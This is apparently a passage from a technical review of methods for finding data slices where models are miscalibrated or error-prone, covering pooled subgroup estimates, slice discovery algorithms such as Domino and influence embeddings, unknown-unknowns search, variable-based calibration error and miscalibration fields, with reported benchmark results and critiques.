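2. Estimate its noise. Variance estimates from tiny slices are unreliable, so the method assumes that the variance of Zₐ is σ²/nₐ, where nₐ is the size of the slice, and estimates a single σ² from all slices together.
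3. Describe each slice by a list φₐ of yes-or-no features. The diabetes example has 10 features for single attributes (four races, four age bands and two genders) and 32 for the full combinations. The auditor can add explanatory features, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays.
4. Fit a linear model, θ₀ + θ·φₐ, by minimising

 Σ (nₐ/σ²) × (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of θ).

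The first term keeps the model close to the ordinary estimates, especially in large slices. The second penalises every feature the model uses. λ can be chosen by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest. At λ = 0 the model reproduces the ordinary estimates, and at a very large λ it gives every slice the same value.

Suppose an agent's overall confidence gap is 0.02, deletions add 0.10 and a certain database adds 0.05. The model would predict a gap of 0.17 for deletions in that database, even if the log contained only six such deletions. It would add a separate term for the combination only if the term improved the fit by more than the penalty.

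Herlihy and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing 5,000 cases from about 74,000 hospital admissions and comparing the estimates with the values in the full set. It was much more accurate than the ordinary estimates, especially for slices of 25 cases or fewer. Two older methods that pull noisy estimates towards a common average did about as well. Ordinary intervals are too narrow for these deliberately biased estimates, so the team used a specialised bootstrap. Its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

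The same framework can test whether a model does worse on a combination of groups than its results on each group would suggest. In data from five commercial speech recognisers, an analysis of 4,282 audio clips supported an additional effect for combinations of race and gender. But the clips came from only 105 speakers. After averaging the results by speaker, race and gender each still mattered, but the evidence for the additional effect disappeared.

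Herlihy and colleagues applied the method to accuracy and error rates, not to confidence gaps. The method requires the ordinary estimates to be unbiased, which is true of the signed gap but not of binned ECE. Pooling may also hide silent failures in an audit. If deletions fail only in one database, and the log contains six deletions from that database, the model will pull that slice's estimate towards the average for other deletions.

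### Calibration by language

Language is an easy slice to define in advance because the language of every question is known. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in eight families of language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and their confidence was the probability of the chosen option. The table gives results for MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 15 languages. The columns for other languages are averages over the 14 non-English languages.

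| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Olmo3 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

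Seven of the eight models were better calibrated in English, and for all eight, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in English. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language, so a confidence threshold that sends too many of LLaMA3's non-English answers to review could send too few of Aya's.

The worst group here depends on whether accuracy or calibration is measured. Aya's accuracy was lowest in Yoruba, at 0.26, but its expected calibration error was highest in Korean, at 0.32, where its accuracy was 0.45. LLaMA3 had its second-lowest accuracy in Yoruba but was better calibrated there than in any other language except English.

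Some of LLaMA3's figures are hard to reconcile. Its accuracy was 52% in Spanish but 23% in Chinese, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The low Chinese score looks more like a problem with prompting or scoring than a lack of knowledge. The reported ECE of 0.42 and AUROC of 0.51 for Chinese would imply a Brier score of about 0.35, but the reported one is 0.20. Without Chinese, LLaMA3's average ECE outside English falls only to about 0.22, so the contrast with English doesn't depend on Chinese.

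### Overconfidence by demographic group

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, examined 12 groups defined by race and education among 4,591 respondents to a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of American adults. A model built from decision trees predicted, on a five-point scale, how each person viewed AI's likely impact. Rafe and Das repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data and averaged the results.

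The confidence gap ranged from 0.017 for people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education to 0.116 for Hispanic college graduates. Mean confidence was nearly the same in every group, between 0.56 and 0.58, while accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.55.

Rafe and Das give no intervals for these gaps, and chance could explain most of the variation. Some groups were small. There were 209 Hispanic college graduates, and the group with the lowest gap had 144 people. If each person counts as one independent prediction, the average squared standard error is about 0.001. The observed variance between the 12 gaps is about 0.0008, so the correction from Lum and colleagues leaves no clear sign of real differences between the groups. This check is rough, because averaging over many divisions reduces the noise somewhat, while the survey's weights, which make the sample match the population,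 increase it. The overall overconfidence of about 0.05 is much better supported, because it draws on all 4,591 people.

The study also shows how noise affects attempts to correct each slice separately. Rafe and Das used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers designed to include the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for everyone, they measured how much more often the sets included the right answer for the best group than for the worst. This gap, calculated within each of 100 divisions of the data, averaged 13.5 percentage points. When they first averaged each group's result over all 100 divisions, the gap was only 5.6 points, so much of the larger figure came from picking the extremes of noisy estimates.

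Giving each group its own threshold increased the difference from 13.5 points to 14.7, because the thresholds for small groups overfitted the few cases available. Rafe and Das then moved each group's threshold towards the common one, giving the group's own value a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of cases used to set it. This reduced the difference to 13.3 points, close to the original 13.5.

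### Slices missing from the list

None of these methods can measure a slice that isn't on the list, such as the deletions in synchronised folders from the earlier examples. If an agent makes 400 predictions about deletions at confidence 0.95 and is wrong only on the 20 that involve those folders, its accuracy is also 0.95, so the deletion slice has a confidence gap of zero. More data would narrow the interval around zero without revealing the problem.

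Which slices go on the list usually depends on the available records. *Beyond Metadata* notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the information developers have. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), performance on chest X-rays can fall because of properties of the image signal that clinical records don't contain. Dividing the images by age, sex or hospital would miss such a failure, but an algorithm may still be able to find it from the images themselves.

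## Algorithms that search for high-error slices

A slice discovery method leaves the trained model fixed and searches labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Training examples are unsuitable because a large network often fits them almost perfectly, and its few errors on them reveal little about new inputs.

### The formal problem

Later papers build on a definition by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. Each example has an input x and a true label t. The data also contain slices that nobody has marked, and the model underperforms on a slice S if

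accuracy(S) < accuracy(outside S) − ε,

where the analyst chooses the margin ε. The method receives the model and the pairs (x, t), but not the slices. It returns slicing functions ψ(x, t), which equal 1 for the examples they select and 0 for the rest. The search succeeds if every hidden slice S has a slicing function for which

P(x in S | ψ(x, t) = 1) > β,

where β is another chosen threshold. This condition requires precision but not coverage. A function that selects ten examples, all from a hidden slice of a thousand, passes.

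The slicing function may also use the true label, which is harmless when a developer only wants to understand past errors. To turn a discovered slice into a review rule, the developer has to redefine it using only the input and measure the error rate again.

The hard part of slice discovery is finding errors that have something in common, since the labels already show which predictions are wrong. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) looked at the driving photos on which an object detector had the highest loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) and saw hardly any common pattern. A slice must be coherent as well as high in error, and researchers define coherence in different ways.

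### Searching a table by combining conditions

In a table, a candidate slice is a combination of column values, such as "action = delete and folder = synchronised". Eyuboglu and colleagues cite SliceFinder (2019) and SliceLine (2021) as work on tabular data. These slices are hard to search because there are so many combinations. Twenty columns with ten values each allow about 7 × 10²⁰, because each column can take any of its values or stay unrestricted.

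A search can work upwards from single conditions to pairs, then triples. It needs a score that balances error against size, since otherwise a slice of one wrong prediction would always win. For N predictions in all, one such score is

score(S) = a × (error rate in S / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − a) × (N / |S| − 1),

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The table applies it, with a = 0.95, to an invented log of 10,000 predictions, of which 10% are wrong.

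| Slice | Predictions | Errors | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | 500 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Deleting files in synchronised folders | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| Deleting files in synchronised folders at night | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | −18.30 |
| Reading files | 3,000 | 40 | 0.01 | −0.94 |

Pruning makes the search feasible. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove predictions, so no narrower version of "reading files" can contain more than 40 errors. Even if a condition kept all 40 and removed only correct predictions, the score would stay below −0.9, because the size penalty would grow faster than the reward. The search can therefore skip every combination that includes "reading files".

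The result is a readable rule, and an agent can apply it before acting if it knows the column values by then.

### Clustering text and images with Domino

Text and images have no columns to combine, so most methods start from an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar inputs get similar lists. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, has four steps:

1. **Embed the inputs.** Domino uses models trained on pairs of inputs and text, such as CLIP, whose training set had 400 million images with captions. An image and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings.
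2. **Fit a mixture model.** This treats each example as if it came from one of 25 clusters. Cluster j has a share πⱼ of the data, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predicted labels. With zᵢ for the embedding of example i and t̂ᵢ for its predicted label, the fit maximises

 Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ × P(zᵢ | j) × P(tᵢ | j)^γ × P(t̂ᵢ | j)^γ.

3. **Pick the bad clusters.** Domino compares the distributions of predicted and true labels within each cluster and returns the clusters where they differ most.
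4. **Describe them.** Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, so that the description captures what sets the slice apart. It then returns the phrase whose embedding matches best. For one set of photos, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of 10,000 common words.

The exponent γ controls the balance between error and coherence. At γ = 0, the model would cluster by similarity alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which pushes examples with different labels or predictions into different clusters, separating false alarms from missed cases, for instance. A simpler approach appends each example's loss to its embedding before clustering. They found that this often fails, probably because the other numbers in the embedding outweigh the loss.

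### Grouping errors by their cause

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), Wang, Adebayo and colleagues define a slice as coherent if its errors have the same cause, which they look for in the training data. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model. Each test example therefore has one influence value for every training example, which gives too many values to cluster directly. Wang and colleagues compress these values into an "influence embedding" of 100 numbers, built so that the dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence of one example on the other. They then group the embeddings around K centres with the standard K-means algorithm.

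If only the last layer of the network counts, two examples tend to land in the same cluster when

[(t − p) · (t′ − p′)] × [r · r′]

is large. Here t is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, p holds the predicted probabilities, and r is the network's internal representation of the input. The second factor is large when the inputs look alike to the network, and the first when the predictions are wrong in the same direction. The formula does the job of Domino's γ without a setting to tune.

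This method can trace a slice back to the training data. In one set of photos, it grouped vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that most harmed predictions on this slice all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a snake. However, the method needs the model's weights and training data, whereas Domino needs only the model's outputs and so also works with commercial models.

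The error rates of such slices can be misleading. On 7,600 news stories, a classifier with 93% accuracy got only 3% right in the nine worst slices, which held 452 stories. One of these slices consisted of 45 business stories that the classifier had all labelled as world news, perhaps because they named a country. But the classifier presumably gets many other business stories about foreign countries right, and clustering on t − p separates those from the errors. Its accuracy on new business stories that name a country should therefore be higher than 0%. In another slice, of 139 stories, Wang and colleagues suspected that the labels were wrong rather than the predictions.

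### Putting coherence into the objective

Yu and colleagues argue that clustering pursues coherence only indirectly, and their method optimises it together with error. It links each example to its k nearest neighbours in an embedding. A slice is coherent if its members have many links to one another, and "manifold compactness" is the number of these links divided by the number of members. The method gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

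Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn,

where lᵢ is the loss on example i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise, λ sets the importance of coherence, and α caps the slice's share of the n examples. The αn examples with the largest weights form the slice. To find another, the analyst removes these examples and runs the search again.

Counting links avoids a problem with straight-line distance, which can make a narrower slice look less coherent than the broader one that contains it. In a collection of celebrity photos, blond men should be a more coherent slice than blond people in general, yet the variance of their embeddings was higher (39.6 against 36.2). Compactness, which is based on links, increased every time Yu and colleagues narrowed a slice of these photos.

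The objective uses loss instead of class labels, so it also applies to tasks other than classification. In the driving photos, the search found a slice of night scenes where a detector's average precision for pedestrians was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to describe a slice of text. They searched comments that human raters had marked as toxic and found a slice where a classifier recognised only 25.2% as toxic, compared with 61.2% for all toxic comments. They gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole set and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT's answer was that the comments in the slice criticised conservatism and defended marginalised groups. After reading the comments, the researchers concluded that the classifier tends to label toxic comments as harmless when they praise minorities.

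Unlike Domino, a language model isn't limited to a fixed list of phrases. But it can find a difference between any two small samples, so its description is only a hypothesis until someone measures the error rate on new comments that fit it. The search also covered only comments already known to be toxic, and a live system could not know which comments are toxic.

### Tests with planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of the slices on which a real model fails, so researchers test slice discovery algorithms on slices they plant themselves. Eyuboglu and colleagues altered training data by making a subtype rare (1 to 10% of its class), tying the label to a misleading attribute, or giving up to 30% of a subtype the wrong label. They trained a model on each altered data set and kept the cases where accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice. This produced 1,235 test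 cases with photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity.

Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of these cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photos, its top description was the name of the slice or a synonym in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. Using embeddings from separately trained models instead of the classifier's internal features improved Domino's results on photos by nearly 15 points. But where the classifier relied on a misleading attribute, grouping examples by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's mixture model.

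Methods are usually scored by precision-at-10, which is the fraction of a discovered slice's ten most strongly assigned examples that belong to the planted slice. The table gives the photo results from two studies that compared Domino with a newer method.

| Planted weakness | Domino, in Wang and colleagues | Influence embeddings | Domino, in Yu and colleagues | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
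| Rare subtype | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Misleading attribute | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Both newer methods beat Domino in every row of the table. They can't be ranked against each other from these results, because Yu and colleagues used a set of 886 cases, and Domino's scores differ by about 0.1 between the studies. On a separate benchmark of simple synthetic images, influence embeddings found 91% of the planted weaknesses, while Domino found 64%. But influence embeddings also had a higher false discovery rate, at 0.15 compared with 0.07 for Domino.

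These scores can be too low because a trained model may have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random, and recovery was often higher. The scores can also be too high because the benchmark only includes slices where the model does badly enough, and they report that weaker slices are particularly hard to find. None of the test cases contains text or an agent's actions.

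### Searching with few labels

All of these methods require knowing which predictions are wrong, and finding out can be slow. For example, checking a prediction of program output in MLE-World requires running the program, which may train for hours.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, start with unlabelled data and ask annotators for labels in batches of 25. They define a failure pattern as a connected group of at least ten wrong predictions in a network of nearest neighbours. After each batch, a statistical model, a Gaussian process, updates each unlabelled example's estimated chance of error, raising it near known errors and lowering it near correct predictions. Once a pattern is confirmed, the method treats its members as correct, which steers the search elsewhere.

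The next batch depends on a matrix

L = θS + (1 − θ)P,

where S measures the similarity between examples and P holds the estimated chances of error. The method looks for the batch with the largest determinant of L, a quantity that falls when the batch contains near-duplicates. At θ = 1 it only looks for variety, and at θ = 0 it only follows up on suspected errors.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested this on 15 sets of about 6,000 images from the Domino benchmark. With θ at 0 or 0.25, the method needed labels for 11% of the data on average to find its first pattern, while random selection needed 33%. With labels for 20% of the data, it found 28 to 33% of all patterns for θ between 0 and 0.5, while random selection found 6% and selecting for variety alone found 7%. Two standard methods for choosing training examples did worse than random selection, probably because they select examples that would improve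 the model rather than examples that reveal groups of errors.

Sometimes the errors are known but nobody has sorted them into slices. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors by GPT-5, which said that Montreal is further north than London and that moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris means going south. Both errors could come from associating cold places with the north. In active slice discovery, an algorithm chooses an example, and a person judges whether it belongs to the same slice as earlier ones. These judgments train a detector, which then sorts the remaining examples.

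Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The most effective strategy was to ask about the comments on which the detector was least certain. The best detector of comments that readers disagreed with reached 85.8% accuracy using 250 of the 12,504 available answers. Detectors for comments that mention women or Christians needed a few hundred answers, while some detectors for slices based on readers' reactions hardly improved with fewer than 1,000.

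The accuracy figure is weaker evidence if the slice is small. If 20% of comments belonged to it, a detector that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose these slices in advance and don't report how often a model was wrong on them. The experiment shows that a detector can learn a category from few answers, but it doesn't show that a detector can find a category where a model fails.

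### Hard slices that low confidence already flags

Searching for errors does not by itself favor silent errors over others. The table compares ways of ranking the four action types from the earlier example, where a person reviews every prediction with confidence below 0.9. For a prediction with confidence c, the log loss is −log(c) if the prediction is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong, calculated here as if every prediction had its slice's mean confidence.

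| Action type | Error rate | Mean log loss | Error rate at confidence 0.9 or more | Mean of c − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 0.40 | 0.67 | No predictions | 0.00 |
| Sending messages | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.30 | +0.25 |
| Renaming files | 0.20 | 0.50 | No predictions | 0.00 |
| Editing text | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 | +0.09 |

Searching by error rate ranks the "running tests" slice first. Log loss penalises confident errors more, so it ranks "sending messages" first, but it still places two calibrated slices above "editing text", where the model is overconfident. The last two columns correspond to two ways of changing what the search targets, and both keep only the slices where errors go unreviewed.

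### Searching only among confident predictions

The easier change is to discard every prediction below the review threshold and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. Any error it finds is one the reviewer would have missed. This also finds the earlier slice with confidences of 0.95 and 0.45, whose confident errors didn't show up in its overall confidence gap of zero.

Keeping only predictions above a confidence threshold leaves less data to search, and differences in confidence above the threshold don't affect the ranking. A slice with an average confidence of 0.90 and a 10% error rate would rank above one with an average confidence of 0.99 and a 5% error rate, even though the first slice is calibrated and the second has five times as many errors as its confidence implies.

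### Replacing error with confidence minus outcome

The other change keeps all the data but replaces each error with c − y, whose mean over a slice is the confidence gap. The difference has to keep its sign, because taking absolute values ranks the merely hard slice first again. If every prediction has its slice's mean confidence, the mean absolute difference is 0.48 for running tests and 0.32 for sending messages.

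The methods need different adjustments:

- **Table search** needs a new pruning rule. The number of errors can't rise when a condition narrows a slice, but the sum of c − y can, because removing a correct prediction removes a negative term. A safe upper limit is the sum of c over the wrong predictions alone. The score should also use the difference from the overall gap instead of the ratio, since the overall gap may be close to zero.
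- **Domino** compares predicted labels with true ones when it picks clusters. With predicted probabilities in place of predicted labels, the same comparison would give the mean probability of each class minus its actual frequency.
- **Influence embeddings** already contain t − p, which is outcome minus confidence for each class. Confident errors produce the largest values, but the method still selects slices by accuracy.
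- **Manifold compactness** accepts any number in place of the loss, so c − y fits in directly. The search can still favour individual predictions that turned out wrong, so the gap has to be measured again on new data.

Searching on the average of c − y misses the slice with confidences of 0.95 and 0.45, which the filter catches. It also returns slices where confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 0.2, although a reviewer sees all of those predictions. Applying the filter before searching on c − y avoids both problems but leaves a smaller sample.

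None of these experiments tests either change. PlaneSpot, an earlier method, comes closest because it includes the model's confidence among the features it clusters. It found 85% of the planted weaknesses in the synthetic images but scored below Domino on all three types of slice in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. Neither benchmark tests whether PlaneSpot finds overconfidence, because both plant errors without controlling the model's confidence in them.

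Researchers could use the simulated models of Eyuboglu and colleagues to properly test whether a method finds confident errors, because they can set the models' predicted probabilities. They would plant two slices with the same error rate in each data set, one with low-confidence predictions and one with high-confidence predictions, and give a method credit only for returning the high-confidence slice.

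## Algorithms that search for overconfident slices

Researchers were searching for confident errors before any of the methods in the previous section existed. They called wrong predictions made with high confidence "unknown unknowns" and those made with low confidence "known unknowns", because low confidence is already a sign of possible error. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) took these terms from earlier work in which people searched for unknown unknowns by hand, and proposed what they believed was the first algorithm to find them.

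### Spending a labelling budget on confident predictions

One example is a classifier trained on photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the classifier may ignore noses and whiskers and then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

The method needs only the model's outputs on unlabelled inputs and a person who can label a limited number of them. The user picks a critical class, where false alarms are costly, and the search covers only inputs that the model assigns to this class with confidence above a threshold. It has three steps:

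1. **Partition the inputs.** The algorithm lists candidate rules, each a combination of conditions on the features, and picks a set of rules that covers every input. It prefers short rules whose members have similar features and similar confidence.
2. **Sample every group once.** A person labels one random member of each group.
3. **Choose the most promising group, again and again.** The next label goes to the group with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average reward so far, where an error earns 1, a correct prediction earns 0, and the cost of the label comes off. The other is a bonus that is large for groups with few labels.

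Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines that he has hardly tried. Here the machines also run dry, because each label removes one input from its group. The algorithm therefore gives an old result the weight

(inputs left in the group now) / (inputs left when the result came in).

If a group had 60 unlabelled inputs when an error turned up and has 30 now, that error counts half.

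Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four data sets with a known mismatch between training and test data. They deleted subgroups from the training data for two tasks, classifying film reviews and classifying sentences as subjective or objective. They trained a third model on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. They trained the fourth only on pictures of black dogs and of cats of other colours. The confidence threshold was 0.65, and the budget covered 20% of the inputs above that threshold.

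The confident errors clustered. The entropy of their distribution over the groups was 32 to 37% lower than over random groups of the same sizes. When the bandit rules were compared on the same groups, the new rule lost the least reward on three data sets, but a standard rule did slightly better on the book reviews. On the photos, the whole method beat selecting images at random, selecting those with the least confident predictions, and selecting those least like the training data. It correctly sampled white chihuahuas and brown dogs often and white cats rarely, since the training data contained white cats.

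The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example where the second assumption could fail. A model predicts which students will pass a maths course. Most students in its training data already knew the material, so it learned to associate spending little time on the videos with passing. It then confidently predicts a pass for a struggling student who gives up on the videos. If none of the recorded features reflect prior knowledge, no partition based on them will isolate such students.

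### Errors that the confidence already allows for

*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) objects to the definition of unknown unknowns because even a calibrated model can be wrong on up to 35% of the predictions searched when the confidence threshold is 0.65.

A bandit algorithm that gets a reward of 1 for each error it finds may sample mostly from a calibrated group with many errors and too little from an overconfident group with fewer. The 2018 paper's method therefore searches for overconfident errors. In tests on four data sets, it tended to score higher on a "standardized discovery ratio" than bandits, coverage-based search and picking the least confident predictions.

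Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, point out that if a search values every error equally, the fiftieth misclassified white dog counts as much as the first, and the user learns little about the model's other weaknesses. They instead score a set of errors by how well it covers the inputs the model is likely to receive. Their search beat bandit methods on four data sets.

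*FALCON-Discover* (2026) still defines a dangerous prediction as one that is wrong with confidence above a threshold. To find such predictions, the method also checks how well nearby training examples support a prediction and whether the prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. Both signals are available before the outcome is known, so a rule for choosing which predictions to review could use them.

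### Plotting confidence against one variable

A simpler way to find overconfidence is to plot it. In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kelly and Smyth (2023) plot the actual error rate and the predicted error (1 minus confidence) as smooth curves against a variable such as a patient's age. The model is overconfident wherever the actual error is higher than the predicted error.

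To summarise the plot in one number, they average the absolute confidence gap over the values of v:

VECE = average over v of |mean confidence at v − accuracy at v|.

Variable-based expected calibration error (VECE) is calculated like ECE, except that the bins are ranges of a variable v instead of ranges of confidence. In one example, a model that predicts heart disease had an ECE of only 0.007 after recalibration, but its VECE for age was 0.020. The model was underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and overconfident for older ones.

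Kelly and Smyth prove that ECE and VECE can differ widely, so neither can replace the other. Suppose a two-class model always reports confidence 0.75, but is right every time for people under 50 and half the time for everyone else. If the two age groups are equally large, ECE is zero and VECE is 0.25. With many classes, the difference can approach 0.5. Conversely, if a model is right 75% of the time at every age, but reports confidence 0.5 for a random half of its predictions and 1 for the others, VECE is zero and ECE is 0.25.

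They also prove that the two are equal if the model is overconfident at every confidence level and every value of v. That is common before recalibration, as the table shows. The "after" columns use whichever standard recalibration method worked best.

| Task and variable | ECE before | VECE before | ECE after | VECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by age | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.017 | 0.096 |
| Response to bank marketing, by age | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
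| Sentiment of reviews, by length | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Object in a photo, by human reaction time | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Before recalibration, the income model's confidence was near 1 at every age, although its error rate peaked at around age 50. Recalibration lowered its confidence by about the same amount for everyone. Its average confidence was then correct, but the model remained overconfident between 35 and 65 and became underconfident outside that range. On the reviews, however, recalibration removed most of the miscalibration across review lengths, so a low ECE does not always hide miscalibrated slices.

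Ranking all recorded variables by VECE turns the plot into a basic search. For the income model, years of education came first at 0.100, just ahead of age. An auditor of an agent could rank step number, command length and file size the same way. But the ranking takes one variable at a time, so it can miss an error that occurs only when two conditions hold together.

### Estimating the confidence gap at every input

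Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do without a chosen variable. Their "miscalibration field" assigns a confidence gap to every input x:

g(x) = E[c − y | x] = c − m,

where m is the true chance that the prediction is right, as in the earlier decomposition of the Brier score. (They subtract the other way round.) Nobody can measure g(x) directly, because each input usually occurs once and its outcome is either 0 or 1. The method therefore averages c − y over similar inputs, and most of the work goes into learning which inputs should count as similar.

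A small neural network φ turns each input into a point, and the weight of example i in the estimate for x falls with the distance between their points:

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

ĝ(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ)(cᵢ − yᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ).

This is kernel smoothing, and the bandwidth σ controls how much weight the average gives to distant points. For language models, φ is computed from the model's internal representation of the question.

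The network learns by maximising the average of ĝ(x)². The earlier example of reading and deleting files shows why. If φ mixes the two types of action, the gaps of −0.15 and +0.15 cancel, and the objective is close to zero. If φ separates them, the averages are −0.15 and +0.15, and the objective is 0.0225, which equals the grouping loss. In general, if the averages are accurate, the objective can't exceed the sum of grouping loss and mapping error, so maximising it means arranging the inputs to expose as much avoidable error as possible.

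But φ could also cheat by moving every example far from all others. Each average would then contain a single outcome, and the objective would rise to 0.16, the whole Brier score including its noise. This is the slice of one again. To prevent it, the method adds up the weights around each example, which gives its effective number of neighbours Mᵢ, and minimises

−(mean of ĝ(xᵢ)²) + λ × (mean of max(0, 20 − Mᵢ)²).

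The parameter λ controls the strength of a penalty on examples with fewer than 20 effective neighbours. An average over 20 neighbours is still noisy, with a standard error of about 0.09 at an accuracy of 0.8, so the analyst has to check any regions on held-out data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use 80% of the data to train φ and supply the neighbours, 10% to choose σ and λ, and 10% for the final test. They choose the σ and λ that give the lowest Brier score when they add the estimated correction to the confidence.

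### How well the field recovers planted miscalibration

In the simulation with three clusters described earlier, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, although the method never saw the cluster labels. In other simulations, overconfidence and underconfidence alternated in waves across the inputs. The method recovered the field well unless the waves were both weak and closely spaced. A neural network trained to predict c − y directly, without averaging over neighbours, failed on the two most closely spaced patterns even when the miscalibration was strong.

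Choosing the settings is harder when miscalibration is weak. Over all the wave simulations, the chosen settings gave a median correlation only 0.008 below the best available, but in two of the five simulations with the weakest signal, the gap was 0.41 and 0.56. A gap of 0.56 means that another setting did much better, although Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that all settings perform about equally in such cases. The simulated inputs also had only two dimensions, which makes finding neighbours much easier than it is for text.

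### Uneven confidence in twelve language models

The twelve language models had 1 to 14 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice tests: MedMCQA on medicine, and MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro on many subjects. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. In the fourth benchmark, HH-RLHF, the model judged which of two responses a person had preferred.

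For each model-benchmark pair, the researchers formed one slice from the test inputs with an estimated gap above 0.05 and another from those below −0.05. They then measured how much the calibration error in the worse slice exceeded that of the whole test set. The table counts the models for which this excess was large or close to zero.

| Benchmark | Models with an excess of 0.06 or more | Models with 0.005 or less | Largest excess |
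|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.132 |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.124 |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0.084 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.110 |

Of the 48 pairs, 18 had a slice that was clearly worse than average, and in 13 the search found almost nothing. A model can have an excess near zero and still be miscalibrated. In some pairs the field was nearly uniform because the model was about equally overconfident on every kind of question, which ordinary recalibration can fix.

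Unevenness also varied between tasks for the same model. The three Qwen3 models had an excess of about 0.002 on MedMCQA and 0.083 to 0.132 on HH-RLHF. The three Llama models all exceeded 0.06 on MedMCQA. An audit on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how uneven a model will be on another.

With the learned φ, the researchers found a slice worse than the whole in 80% of pairs, compared with 58% when they averaged over neighbours in the language model's own internal representation. That representation groups questions mainly by topic, and nearby questions can have opposite gaps. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the regions of over- and underconfidence cut across school subjects, so slicing by subject would not have revealed them.

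Several details weaken these results. The worst slice for the smallest Gemma model on MMLU-Pro contained about eight test questions (0.7%), and calibration error is biased upwards in slices that small. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worst slice in the 18 uneven pairs averages 41% of the test set, but the sizes they list for those pairs average about 26%. When they shuffled the outcomes before training, the search still found an average excess of 0.063 for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. The excess with the real outcomes was about twice as high, but an excess just above 0.06 is weak evidence by itself.

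Confidence also has a different meaning on HH-RLHF, where it is the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. Suppose the model predicts 0.1 in a region where the true rate is 0.3. The method calls the region underconfident, but the model assigns 90% probability to the second response, which people prefer only 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident for the purposes of a review threshold.

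### Pockets learned from the outcome

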